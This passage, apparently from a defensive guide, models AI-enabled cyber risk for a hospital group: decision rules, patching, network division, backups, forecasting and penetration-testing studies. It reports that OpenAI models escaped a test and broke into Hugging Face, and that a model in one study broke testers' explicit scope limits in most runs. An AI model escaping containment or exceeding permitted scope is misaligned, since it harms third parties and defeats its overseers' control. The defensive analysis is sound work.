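| Full programme | $1.16 million | $1.8 million |

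Compared with doing nothing, hardening costs the group an extra $0.1 million if attackers have no capable AI and saves it $1.5 million if they have broad access. The probability of broad access at which the two choices cost the same is

**extra cost without broad access ÷ (extra cost without broad access + saving with it)**

The break-even probability of broad access for hardening is 0.1 ÷ 1.6, or about 6%. Going from hardening to the full programme costs an extra $0.26 million without broad access and saves $0.7 million with it, so the break-even probability for that step is 0.26 ÷ 0.96, or about 27%.

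Two managers who put the probability of broad access at 35% and 80% disagree widely about the threat, but both should choose the full programme. A manager who puts it at 15% should prefer hardening, and only one who puts it below about 6% has a case for spending nothing.

The two outer states leave out the most likely one, in which attackers use current open-weight models. To include it, the group can state the break-even point as an expected loss. The full programme is the cheapest choice whenever the expected loss without new defences is above $1.67 million a year. Across all three states, the group estimated this loss at $1.94 million, with a range of $1.5 million to $2.7 million. At the bottom of that range, choosing the full programme would be a mistake, but it would cost only about $50,000 a year more than hardening. At the top, it would save about $310,000 a year.

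The choice is more sensitive to how well the defences work. If the full programme cut the loss by 60% instead of 80%, it would cost $1.32 million without broad access and $2.6 million with it, more than hardening in both cases. Learning more about the attackers' models would then not change the choice. The group can test its own defences, for example by hiring people to attack them with an open-weight model, but it cannot inspect a gang's servers to see which models the gang uses.

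### Smallest expected loss or smallest regret

Choosing by break-even probability minimises the expected loss. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed another rule in 1951, for people who don't trust their probabilities. For each state, they work out the regret of each choice, meaning how much more it costs than the best choice for that state. They then pick the choice whose largest regret is smallest.

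| Choice | Regret, no capable AI | Regret, broad access | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | None | $2.2 million | $2.2 million |
| Basic hardening | $0.1 million | $0.7 million | $0.7 million |
| Full programme | $0.36 million | None | $0.36 million |

Under Savage's rule, the group should buy the full programme whatever the probability of broad access, so the two rules give different answers only when that probability is below 27%. At 15%, the expected annual cost is $1.14 million for hardening and about $1.26 million for the full programme. A group that follows Savage's rule would accept about $116,000 a year in extra expected cost to avoid the worse mistake.

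Minimising expected loss uses everything the group knows, and it costs least on average over many separate decisions. But a hospital group rarely makes this decision, and even a health ministry that makes it for 100 organisations doesn't get the full benefit of averaging, because their risks rise together. Expected loss also treats a $20 million loss as exactly 20 times as bad as a $1 million loss, although the larger one might close a hospital.

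Savage's rule needs no probabilities, which makes it easier for a group to agree on, but it gives an unlikely state as much weight as a likely one. If broad access had a probability of 1%, the rule would still favour the full programme, even though its expected cost would be about $330,000 a year higher than that of doing nothing. Someone who wanted a bigger budget could therefore justify it by adding a state with large enough losses, however unlikely.

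A workable compromise is to give the probability as a range. If the whole range lies on one side of the break-even point, the group can minimise expected loss without agreeing on an exact figure. If the range spans the break-even point, running from 15% to 50%, say, the group can reasonably choose the option with the smaller maximum regret.

### When to start

Some defences take so long to install that the group can't wait for proof that it needs them. Under the lead-time rule, if a defence takes longer to install than the diffusion lag, the group should start before anyone sees that attackers have the new capability. Even starting on the day a closed model first shows that capability would be too late to finish before attackers get it.

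Suppose the full programme takes nine months to install and an open-weight model matches a new closed one after 5.5 months. If the group starts when the closed model comes out, it is unprotected for 3.5 months after the open-weight release. If it waits for a published attack, which might appear three months after that release, it is unprotected for 12 months. With broad access, the programme prevents $3.2 million of expected loss a year, so the extra 8.5 months would add about $2.3 million in expected losses and save about $0.7 million on the programme.

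The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, gives similar advice. It warned in May that it is no longer safe to assume that hostile actors will lag many months behind the frontier. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies wrote in an open letter that organisations had "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The article names hospitals among the likely targets. Several signatories sell security products or the models that create the problem, but the measured lag independently supports a window of months.

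Starting early can waste money if the forecast is wrong, but the first stages of a long project are usually cheap and useful either way. Before the group divides its network, it has to list its machines and find out which ones need to communicate. This takes some staff time but doesn't commit the group to the rest of the project.

### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

Two AI companies have applied the lead-time rule to themselves. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They are withholding the methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot judge how hard it would be for another laboratory, or a state service, to find the same weaknesses.

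Both companies are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. According to the statement, the weaknesses do not affect the US standards for these methods and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies still brought their migration forward from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, and will finish critical systems sooner. Three days earlier, they and six other large technology companies had backed the US government's advice to migrate as soon as possible, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

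The government's own timetable is slower. A presidential order from June gives US agencies until 2030 to protect encryption keys on their most important systems, until 2031 to do the same for digital signatures, and until 2035 to finish (Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*). On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate". Some former officials thought recent US moves had more to do with preparing for uncertainty than with any significant break in encryption (Johnson (2026), in *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration*). Experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption still advised businesses to switch quickly (Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

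Work to protect encrypted data needs to start even earlier, because attackers can copy the data now and read it later. The NSA believes that adversaries are already collecting it to do so. The cryptographer Michele Mosca pointed out that if the years data must stay secret, plus the years needed to migrate to new encryption, exceed the years until someone can break the current encryption, some of the data will become readable while it still matters. For example, if patient records must stay private for 30 years and the hospital group needs three years to migrate, the group is already late if someone can break the encryption within the next 33 years.

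The new methods may not stay secure either. A few days before the government's warning, Anthropic published results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the post-quantum standards. It found no practical consequences for today's systems, but wrote that the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that the real measure of readiness is agility, the ability to change algorithms without rebuilding the system. The hospital group writes little of its own encryption, so it would mostly depend on its suppliers for agility. It can ask each one for a migration date now, and refuse to buy a scanner whose encryption nobody can update. The NSA warns that buyers who ignore this may later have to replace the hardware.

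### Seven defences

Several defences work even when defenders don't know which flaw the attacker will use. The installation times in the table are assumptions for a group of six hospitals.

| Defence | Effect on an attack through an unknown flaw | Time to install |
|---|---|---|
| Removing systems from the internet | Blocks it, unless attackers have another way to reach the system | Weeks |
| Patching exposed systems fast | None | 3 months, to change the routine |
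| Dividing the network | Limits how far attackers spread | 9 months |
| Limiting credentials | Limits what a break-in gives them | 3 months |
| Automatic containment | Can stop it, if the attackers' behaviour looks unusual | 6 months |
| Tested backups | Limits the damage, except from stolen data | 2 months |
| Searching the group's own code with AI | May find the flaw first, if it is in that code | 1 month |

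An attacker can't send an exploit over the internet to a machine that doesn't accept connections from the internet, so removing systems from it is the cheapest protection against flaws nobody has found yet. New Zealand's NCSC's *Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that organisations first identify what they have, then decide what needs to be reachable, with particular attention to administrators' login pages and old systems. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds test and development systems, which staff easily forget. The main drawback is inconvenience. A radiologist who reads scans at home will have to connect through a gateway, which itself stays exposed. The laboratory's permanent connection also remains, so the group has to limit what can pass through it.

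Systems that must stay online need fast patches. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, argues in Risky Business' *NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse on surviving the "bugpocalypse"* that faster patching has limits because no patch exists for an unknown flaw. Fast patching still closes the flaws that most attackers use. When staff cannot patch everything, the NCSC advises starting at the edge of the network and working inwards (Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of 'wave of patches'*). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has federal agencies rank flaws by whether the system is exposed, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the exploit, and how much control it gives them. A busy hospital team could use the same criteria.

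Patching targets are easier to set than to meet. CISA cut its deadline for serious flaws to three days in June. Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust had doubted that most organisations could manage this, because many scan for vulnerabilities only once a month or once a quarter (Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*). His company sells security tools, but other data support his doubt. Aspen Digital, a policy programme of the Aspen Institute, reports that the median time to fully resolve a flaw on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities rose from 32 days to 43.

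Dividing a network means putting groups of machines behind internal barriers that let through only the traffic they need. A gang that takes over a receptionist's computer then can't connect directly to the record system. The Australian Signals Directorate reports that in the AI Security Institute's tests, Mythos Preview often got stuck where testers had separated parts of the network, especially between office computers and industrial equipment, and needed more human guidance. Later models have taken over better-protected test networks, so the hospital group should expect barriers only to slow a strong attacker and give staff time to react. The work is slow and expensive because old systems often have connections that nobody wrote down, and a wrong rule can cut a ward off from its test results.

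Limiting credentials reduces what an attacker gains from each machine or password. Staff and programs get only the permissions their work requires, and administrators need a second proof of identity to log in. Where a system can't support a second proof, the Singaporean agency recommends accepting connections only from approved addresses. These limits help against an unknown flaw because an exploit usually gives the attacker the rights of the program it hijacks, as in the PaperCut campaign. In a hospital, the main drawback is delay at the bedside, so doctors need emergency access that works immediately and leaves a record for later review.

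Some attacks now move too quickly for people to respond. In the PaperCut campaign, the fastest takeover of a whole network took five minutes. With automatic containment, software disconnects a machine or locks an account as soon as its behaviour looks suspicious, without waiting for approval. It can catch an attack through an unknown flaw, since the attacker still has to search for passwords and contact other machines after getting in. It is less reliable against an attacker who uses a real employee's password and behaves like that employee.

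Backups work the same way however attackers got in and whichever model they used. Aspen Digital's *Cybersecurity in a Post Mythos World* (2026) suggests that boards ask how long recovery would take if every critical system failed tomorrow, and whether anyone has tested it. Suppose a serious intrusion costs the group $1 million for each of 14 days of cancelled operations, plus $6 million in other expenses. If rehearsals cut the outage to four days, the total falls from $20 million to $10 million, which halves the expected loss in every access state. At least one copy has to be out of reach of the network's administrators, or an intruder with their rights can destroy every copy. Backups don't keep attackers out or undo the theft of patient files.

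AI models can search an organisation's own code for flaws before attackers do. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found in a single release of Firefox, after an earlier Claude model had found 22. The hospital group writes far less code, perhaps only the programs that pass results between its record system and the laboratory. It may benefit more from using models to check for badly configured systems. Aspen Digital notes that the AI Security Institute has done this on its own cloud systems at fairly low cost. New Zealand's NCSC recommends running the model on a test system with few permissions, because it could disrupt a live one. It also recommends checking whether the service sends confidential code to the vendor.

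A search for software flaws is only worth paying for if somebody can deal with the results. Several maintainers of open-source projects asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they lacked the staff to design fixes, according to Aspen Digital.

The group might also want an open-weight model ready for emergencies. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The safeguards on commercial models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help with the investigation, so it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers.

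How much these defences stop together depends on whether they fail against the same attacks. Two measures that each stop half of all attacks would together let through a quarter if they failed independently, but half if the same attacks defeated both, for example by using a stolen administrator's account.

### Equipment that cannot be patched quickly

Hospital scanners are harder to update than laptops. The manufacturer usually has to test and approve each change, updates have to fit around patients' appointments, and the operating system may be too old to get patches at all. Industrial equipment has similar limits. If a water plant can install updates only during its yearly shutdown, a patch that arrives at a random time will wait six months on average.

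Britain's NCSC recommends updating by default but makes an exception for safety-critical systems, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*. It advises replacing technology that no longer gets updates or bringing it back into support. It also warns that some old systems may no longer be viable if nobody can secure them (The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*). This advice is sensible for an old web server, but replacing a working scanner may cost more than the hospital group's entire yearly security budget.

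In the meantime, the group can control what reaches the scanner. It can place the scanner on its own part of the network, let it send images only to the archive, and open the manufacturer's remote connection only while an engineer is using it. If the manufacturer permits it, an allow-list can stop unapproved programs from running. Allow-lists suit medical and industrial devices unusually well because they do the same few jobs every day. A filter can also block known attacks before they arrive, as a web firewall did for one PaperCut target.

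These measures don't remove the flaw, and an attacker who takes over the image archive could still reach the scanner through the one remaining connection. Staff therefore need to practise working without that connection in case the group has to cut it. The lead-time rule matters most here because a replacement may take a year to buy and install. The group should decide now which machines it would replace first, and every new contract should require support for the machine's whole working life.

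### When the defence causes the outage

A patch or a security tool can accidentally cause the same kind of disruption as an attack. In July 2024 a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted hospitals and airlines around the world.

The group can compare the two dangers with another break-even calculation. Suppose an untested patch has a 1% chance of taking the record system down for a day, which would cost $1 million, so the expected cost is $10,000. A day of testing that removed this danger would be worthwhile only if the chance of a $20 million intrusion through the flaw that day were below 0.05%, or one in 2,000. For an internet-facing server that attackers are already exploiting, the chance is probably higher, so the group should patch at once. For an internal system with no known attacks,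 a few days of testing makes sense.

Organisations can also update in stages. NCSC guidance described by The Stack suggested updating internet-facing services within five days and most other software within a week, but also advised testing updates and considering phased rollouts. The hospital group could update the laptops at one hospital in the morning and those at the other five that evening. It has only one record system, so it needs a test copy of that system and a practised way to go back to the old version.

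False alarms cause the same trouble for automatic containment. If the group has 3,000 machines and the software wrongly isolates one in 10,000 of them each day, it will cause about 110 false isolations a year, while the group expects a serious intrusion only about once in ten years. Losing the record system for an hour could harm patients, whereas losing a laptop for that long is a nuisance. The group could let the software isolate office computers and lock ordinary accounts by itself, and have a person on call approve anything that affects the record system or medical devices. That person must be able to answer within minutes, day or night, or the faster attacks will succeed before the approval comes.

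### The official advice and its critics

Governments had published most of these recommendations by the summer of 2026. Singapore's agency published its list early, on 15 April, when it saw no sign that anyone was misusing the new models. The list is the most detailed of the main official ones and separates immediate steps, such as fixing every serious flaw on internet-facing systems and closing dormant accounts, from longer projects, such as dividing networks. In its spring guidance on the coming wave of patches, Britain's NCSC gave more attention to the order of the work and to systems that no longer get updates.

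In a statement to company boards on 22 June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, asked leaders to reduce exposure to the internet, patch faster, deal with old systems, limit access and prepare for incidents. The agencies set no deadlines and gave no costs, but they told leaders to assume that breaches will occur. That assumption favours containment and recovery over trying to keep every attacker out.

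Satter (2026), reporting for Reuters, wrote that the Five Eyes statement gave few details and "mostly restated core cybersecurity advice". The agencies acknowledge that their five actions are "not new, but are now urgent". Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* describes the call to use AI for defence as new. Governments differ in how much weight they give to using AI for defence. Australia told its agencies that they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected", and put AI tools after basic security measures (iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*).

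This advice is often repeated, which is partly a point in its favour. The law firm HSF Kramer noted in July that most attackers still used traditional methods such as stolen passwords. A measure that works against both those attackers and a gang with a strong model is a good choice for a defender who can't tell which they will face. Separate networks and tested backups have long been recommended because defenders can use them without knowing the attacker's tools.

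Some old security habits depend on the attacker being slow. Monthly vulnerability scans, approval meetings before each patch and a security team that works only office hours were tolerable when an exploit took weeks to write. A hospital cannot work out from the advice to "patch promptly" which of these to change, or where the money should come from. Nor can an organisation that can afford only two of the five actions this year learn from the Five Eyes statement which two to choose. It would have to estimate how much each action would reduce its own expected loss, and check how long each would take to put in place.

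## Updating the estimate and finding its errors

The hospital group chose its defences using an invented 15% probability that attackers have unmonitored use of a model as capable as the best restricted one. It should revise that figure when evidence arrives and when months pass without any.

### What silence is worth

Suppose the group starts with a 50% probability that criminals have some new capability. It estimates that if they had it, there would be a 40% chance of seeing evidence, such as an investigator's report, within six months. Six months pass and no evidence appears.

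Imagine 1,000 situations like this one. Criminals have the capability in 500 of them, and evidence appears in 200 of those, which leaves 300 silent. The 500 situations in which criminals lack the capability are all silent too. Of the 800 silent situations, criminals have the capability in 300, so the probability is now 37.5%. This is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability. If *p* is the starting probability and *d* is the chance of seeing evidence of a real capability, then after a silent period

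**new probability = p(1 − d) ÷ (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)**

With only a 10% chance of seeing evidence, the probability falls to about 47%. It would fall to zero only if evidence had been certain to appear. The group should therefore estimate *d* before the period starts. The estimate should be low for careful attackers, because many recorded attacks were discovered through attackers' mistakes.

A second half-year without evidence usually changes the group's estimate less than the first. If criminals with the capability had an independent 40% chance of leaving evidence in each half-year, the second silence would lower the probability from 37.5% to 26%. But if they are equally likely to be careless, with an 80% chance of leaving evidence each half-year, or so careful that they never leave any, the first silence still lowers the probability to 37.5%, while the second lowers it only to 34%. In that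 case, no amount of further silence could bring it below a third.

Attackers can also gain the capability in the meantime. If a new open-weight release at the end of the first six months gives criminals who lacked it a 20% chance of getting it, the probability rises from 37.5% back to 50%.

Evidence that criminals have a capability can also be misleading. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that incident reports rarely show with confidence that AI caused a trend, because the trend may have other causes. If there were a 5% chance of a misleading report even when criminals lacked the capability, a report would raise the probability that they have it from 50% to 89%.

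Six months without evidence, given a 10% chance of seeing some in that time, would lower the hospital group's estimate from 15% to 13.7%. The expected annual loss would fall by about $30,000, to $1.91 million, and the full programme of defences would still be the cheapest choice.

### Events that should trigger a review

An annual review is too infrequent when open-weight models can catch up with closed ones in four months. The group should also review its estimate after any of these events.

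| Event | Part of the estimate it changes |
|---|---|
| A new open-weight release | The probability of each access state, for every kind of attacker |
| A government test result | The chance that an attempt with that model succeeds |
| A theft of weights | The probability that the thief has unmonitored use, or that everyone does if the thief publishes them |
| A changed control | How attackers can get a closed model, and when |
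| An attack on a peer | The number of attempts to expect, and the cost if nearby hospitals are offline too |

Three reports of this kind appeared on 8 December 2026. The AI Security Institute published its results for Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Martin in The Record, Anthropic announced that it would no longer let any customer use Claude to try to break encryption. The Record also reported that a suspected ransomware attack had forced a Paris clinic to cancel nearly 150 operations.

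Only the test result clearly justifies a new figure. Anyone could already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the result affects the chance of success but not the probability of access. The encryption block doesn't affect the group's scenarios, which involve software flaws and stolen passwords. One more ransomware attack is weak evidence of how often gangs attack hospitals, but the group should find out how the attackers got in and check whether the same route is open in its own network.

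Most revisions should be small. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports that expert forecasters change their estimates more often than other people do, and by less each time. Ten news articles about the same test should count as one piece of evidence.

### Attacking one's own network

The group can measure one part of its estimate directly by giving testers permission to attack its network with a current open-weight model. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled version of this exercise. The researchers matched 40 people in pairs by their experience of penetration testing, which means attacking a network with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. One randomly chosen person in each pair could use DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. Each person had eight hours to attack a separate copy of the same isolated network.

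| | With the model | Without it | The model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached internal systems | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Valid findings | 15.3 on average | 5.6 on average | 22 |
| Acted outside the permitted scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

The model alone produced more findings than the average person in either group but never got past the outer systems. It kept working on one website, while some of the people using it told it to try another. A count of findings is therefore a poor measure of how far an attacker would get. Findings also take time to check, and experts rejected a quarter of those the AI-assisted testers submitted.

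The out-of-scope actions are the main danger for a hospital, where an agent that strays from a test system to a working scanner could harm a patient. The model broke explicit limits that the testers had given it. Yu and colleagues recommend enforcing the limits technically, for example with network controls that block every address outside the test.

Tests on live networks also need people watching them. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents and ten professionals on a university network of about 8,000 machines. A researcher watched the agents at all times and could stop them, while one of the university's IT staff monitored the network. No agent went out of scope. The best agent found nine valid flaws and ranked ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It ran on closed models from 2025, so the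 hospital group can learn more from the safety arrangements than from the score.

A cautious first step is to attack a copy of the hospital's network. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in a test version of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real problems. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2026) used a "messy" network because artificial ones can give misleading results, so the hospital's copy should keep the original's forgotten accounts and undocumented connections.

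The group should record how far the attack got, how long the staff took to notice it, and whether automatic containment worked. It should be careful about turning the result into a probability. Its risk table assumes that each attempt with a current open-weight model has a 2.5% chance of success. If 20 attempts all failed, the true chance of success could still be as high as 14%, and the group would need about 120 failures in a row to rule out anything above 2.5%. It would be easier to show that 2.5% is too low, because if it were right, there would be only about a 1% chance of three or more successes in 20 attempts.

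These calculations treat the attempts as independent, but they rarely are. In the study by Yu and colleagues, 12 of the 13 AI-assisted testers who reached internal systems got in through the same website. Two people without AI got in through a gateway that none of the AI-assisted testers managed to exploit. The group should therefore include a human tester or a second model.

Each repeat of the exercise should change only one thing. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) compares an older, human-guided testing system running Kimi K2.5 with a newer, autonomous one running Claude Opus 4.8, but warns that the comparison can't show what caused the difference, because both the model and the system changed.

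### Scoring past forecasts

The second check is to compare old forecasts with what happened. A common measure is the Brier score, which *AIA Forecaster* (2025) defines as the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose the group gives a 70% probability to the statement "By 31 May 2027, the AI Security Institute will report that an open-weight model has completed Zero Energy." If that happens, the score is 0.3², or 0.09. If it doesn't, the score is 0.7², or 0.49. The NCSC's forecast that today's closed frontier is "likely" to be available in open-weight models in 2027 can't be scored this way until somebody gives it a probability and decides which test will settle it.

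Published forecasts of AI progress have a mixed record:

- In 2021, forecasters expected the best score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, to rise from 44% to 57.1%. It reached 67.5%, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).
- In early 2025, security researchers predicted that scores on a programming test would rise from about 60% to 87% within roughly a year. Meserole judges that forecast largely correct.
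- In February 2026, AISI raised its estimate of how fast models' hacking abilities were growing, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then significantly outperformed even the faster trend (Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*).
- AISI expected Zero Energy to hold out "for a lot longer" than it did, as Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports.

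Three of these four forecasts were too low. A Brier score would not show this pattern, because squaring removes the direction of the error, so the group should record the direction separately. If attackers keep gaining access earlier than the group forecast, it should move its remaining forecasts to earlier dates.

A median score can also hide a few bad misses. The expert forecasters in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting* had a median score of 0.0225, which is the score for giving an 85% probability to something that then happened. Their mean score was 0.1573, so some of their forecasts must have been badly wrong.

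Rare events are the hardest to score. If the true chance of a serious intrusion is 10% a year, a manager who always says 10% will average a Brier score of 0.09 over many years, and one who always says zero will average 0.10, so the score barely separates a manager who knows the risk from one who ignores it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends adding two measures. Calibration checks whether events given a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time. The logarithmic score penalises confident mistakes so heavily that a forecast of zero for something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score. The group would also learn faster by forecasting things it can observe every few months, such as model releases, test results and its own patching times.

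### Common errors

One error is to assume that attackers can't do what a vendor's product refuses to do. In the university test, Claude Code refused the task and found nothing, but another agent using the same underlying model did not refuse and came second. In a threat model, the error usually appears as a sentence such as "the model declines these requests", with no mention of other software or models. Refusals matter even less with open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but this hardly affected the testing.

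An estimate can count the same control twice. Suppose safeguards reduce the probability of the third access state, use without safeguards, from 0.30 to 0.15. With five attempts a year at a 4% chance of success each, that state's contribution to the annual risk falls from 6% to 3%. If someone then halves the chance of success "because of safeguards", the contribution falls to 1.5%, which is too low because the safeguards don't apply in that state. A reviewer can find this error by checking whether the same control is given as a reason for two different figures.

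An estimate based on an old test score can understate what models can do now. Rodriguez and colleagues reported in 2025 that a Gemini model solved 12 of 50 hacking challenges but none of the 12 hard ones. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that later that year, success on the hardest tasks in a private set rose from near zero to about 60% within months. On another of the firm's tests, every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025, but by the following summer the open-weight Kimi K3 solved some of the tasks, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

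A score can be out of date even when the model's name hasn't changed. AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, a cyber range no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. A score is suspect if it is undated or older than the diffusion lag.

One error is to treat success on a simulated network as evidence of success against a defended one. After the joint British and American test in July, the agencies said that Kimi K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directed it and gave it initial access (TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*). A threat model that shortens this to "Kimi K3 can take over company networks" omits the limits on the target and the need for direction and initial access.

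Active defenders can greatly reduce the number of machines an attacker takes over. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) added AI defenders to several ranges. On one, the attacking agent took over all 16 machines without a defender and none with one. On another, adding a defender cut the number of machines taken over by 45%. But a smaller defending model locked itself out and failed to change stolen passwords, and the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. Most of the researchers work for a security firm, and the rest work for a company that supplied some of the ranges. The hospital group should count a defence in its estimate only if it has worked in the group's own exercises.

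One error is to treat a vendor's alarming case as typical. A case shows that something can happen, but estimating a rate also requires knowing how many attackers tried. A threat model makes this error when it applies a figure from a single campaign to all attackers, for example by assuming that AI does as much of the work for every gang as Claude did for the state-linked group in 2025.

**Raising every estimate to the worst case** makes the ratings useless for deciding what to protect first, because the record system, the scanners and the public website all get the top rating. Rodriguez and colleagues note that defending everywhere equally is often impossible, and suggest concentrating on the steps that attackers find hardest. The hospital group plans for a stronger attacker than it can prove exists, but it assumes the same attacker for every system, so differences in exposure and harm still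 determine which systems it protects first.

### A record that a reviewer could audit

Each important premise needs one page, and the group should keep replaced pages so that it can score the forecasts later. The probabilities in this example are invented, as before.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Premise | Until 28 February 2027, no criminal group likely to attack us has unmonitored use of a model that can complete Zero Energy. |
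| Source | AI Security Institute: two closed OpenAI models completed it. AI Security Institute: Kimi K3.1 Pro did not. AISI's estimated lag is four to seven months. |
| Date | Written 9 December 2026. Next review by 31 January 2027, or within five working days of a trigger. |
| Probability that the premise is true | 85%, with a range of 60% to 95% |
| What would change it | If an open-weight model completes Zero Energy, lower it to 40%. If someone steals or resells unrestricted access to such a model, estimate it again at once. |
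| Who must act | The security manager revises the probability. The chief operating officer then decides within a week whether to shorten the 30-day patching deadline. Each has a named deputy. |

Someone who did not write the page should review it. They can check whether each source supports the premise, look for newer test results, recalculate the expected loss, and ask the security manager and the chief operating officer what they would do if the probability fell to 40%.
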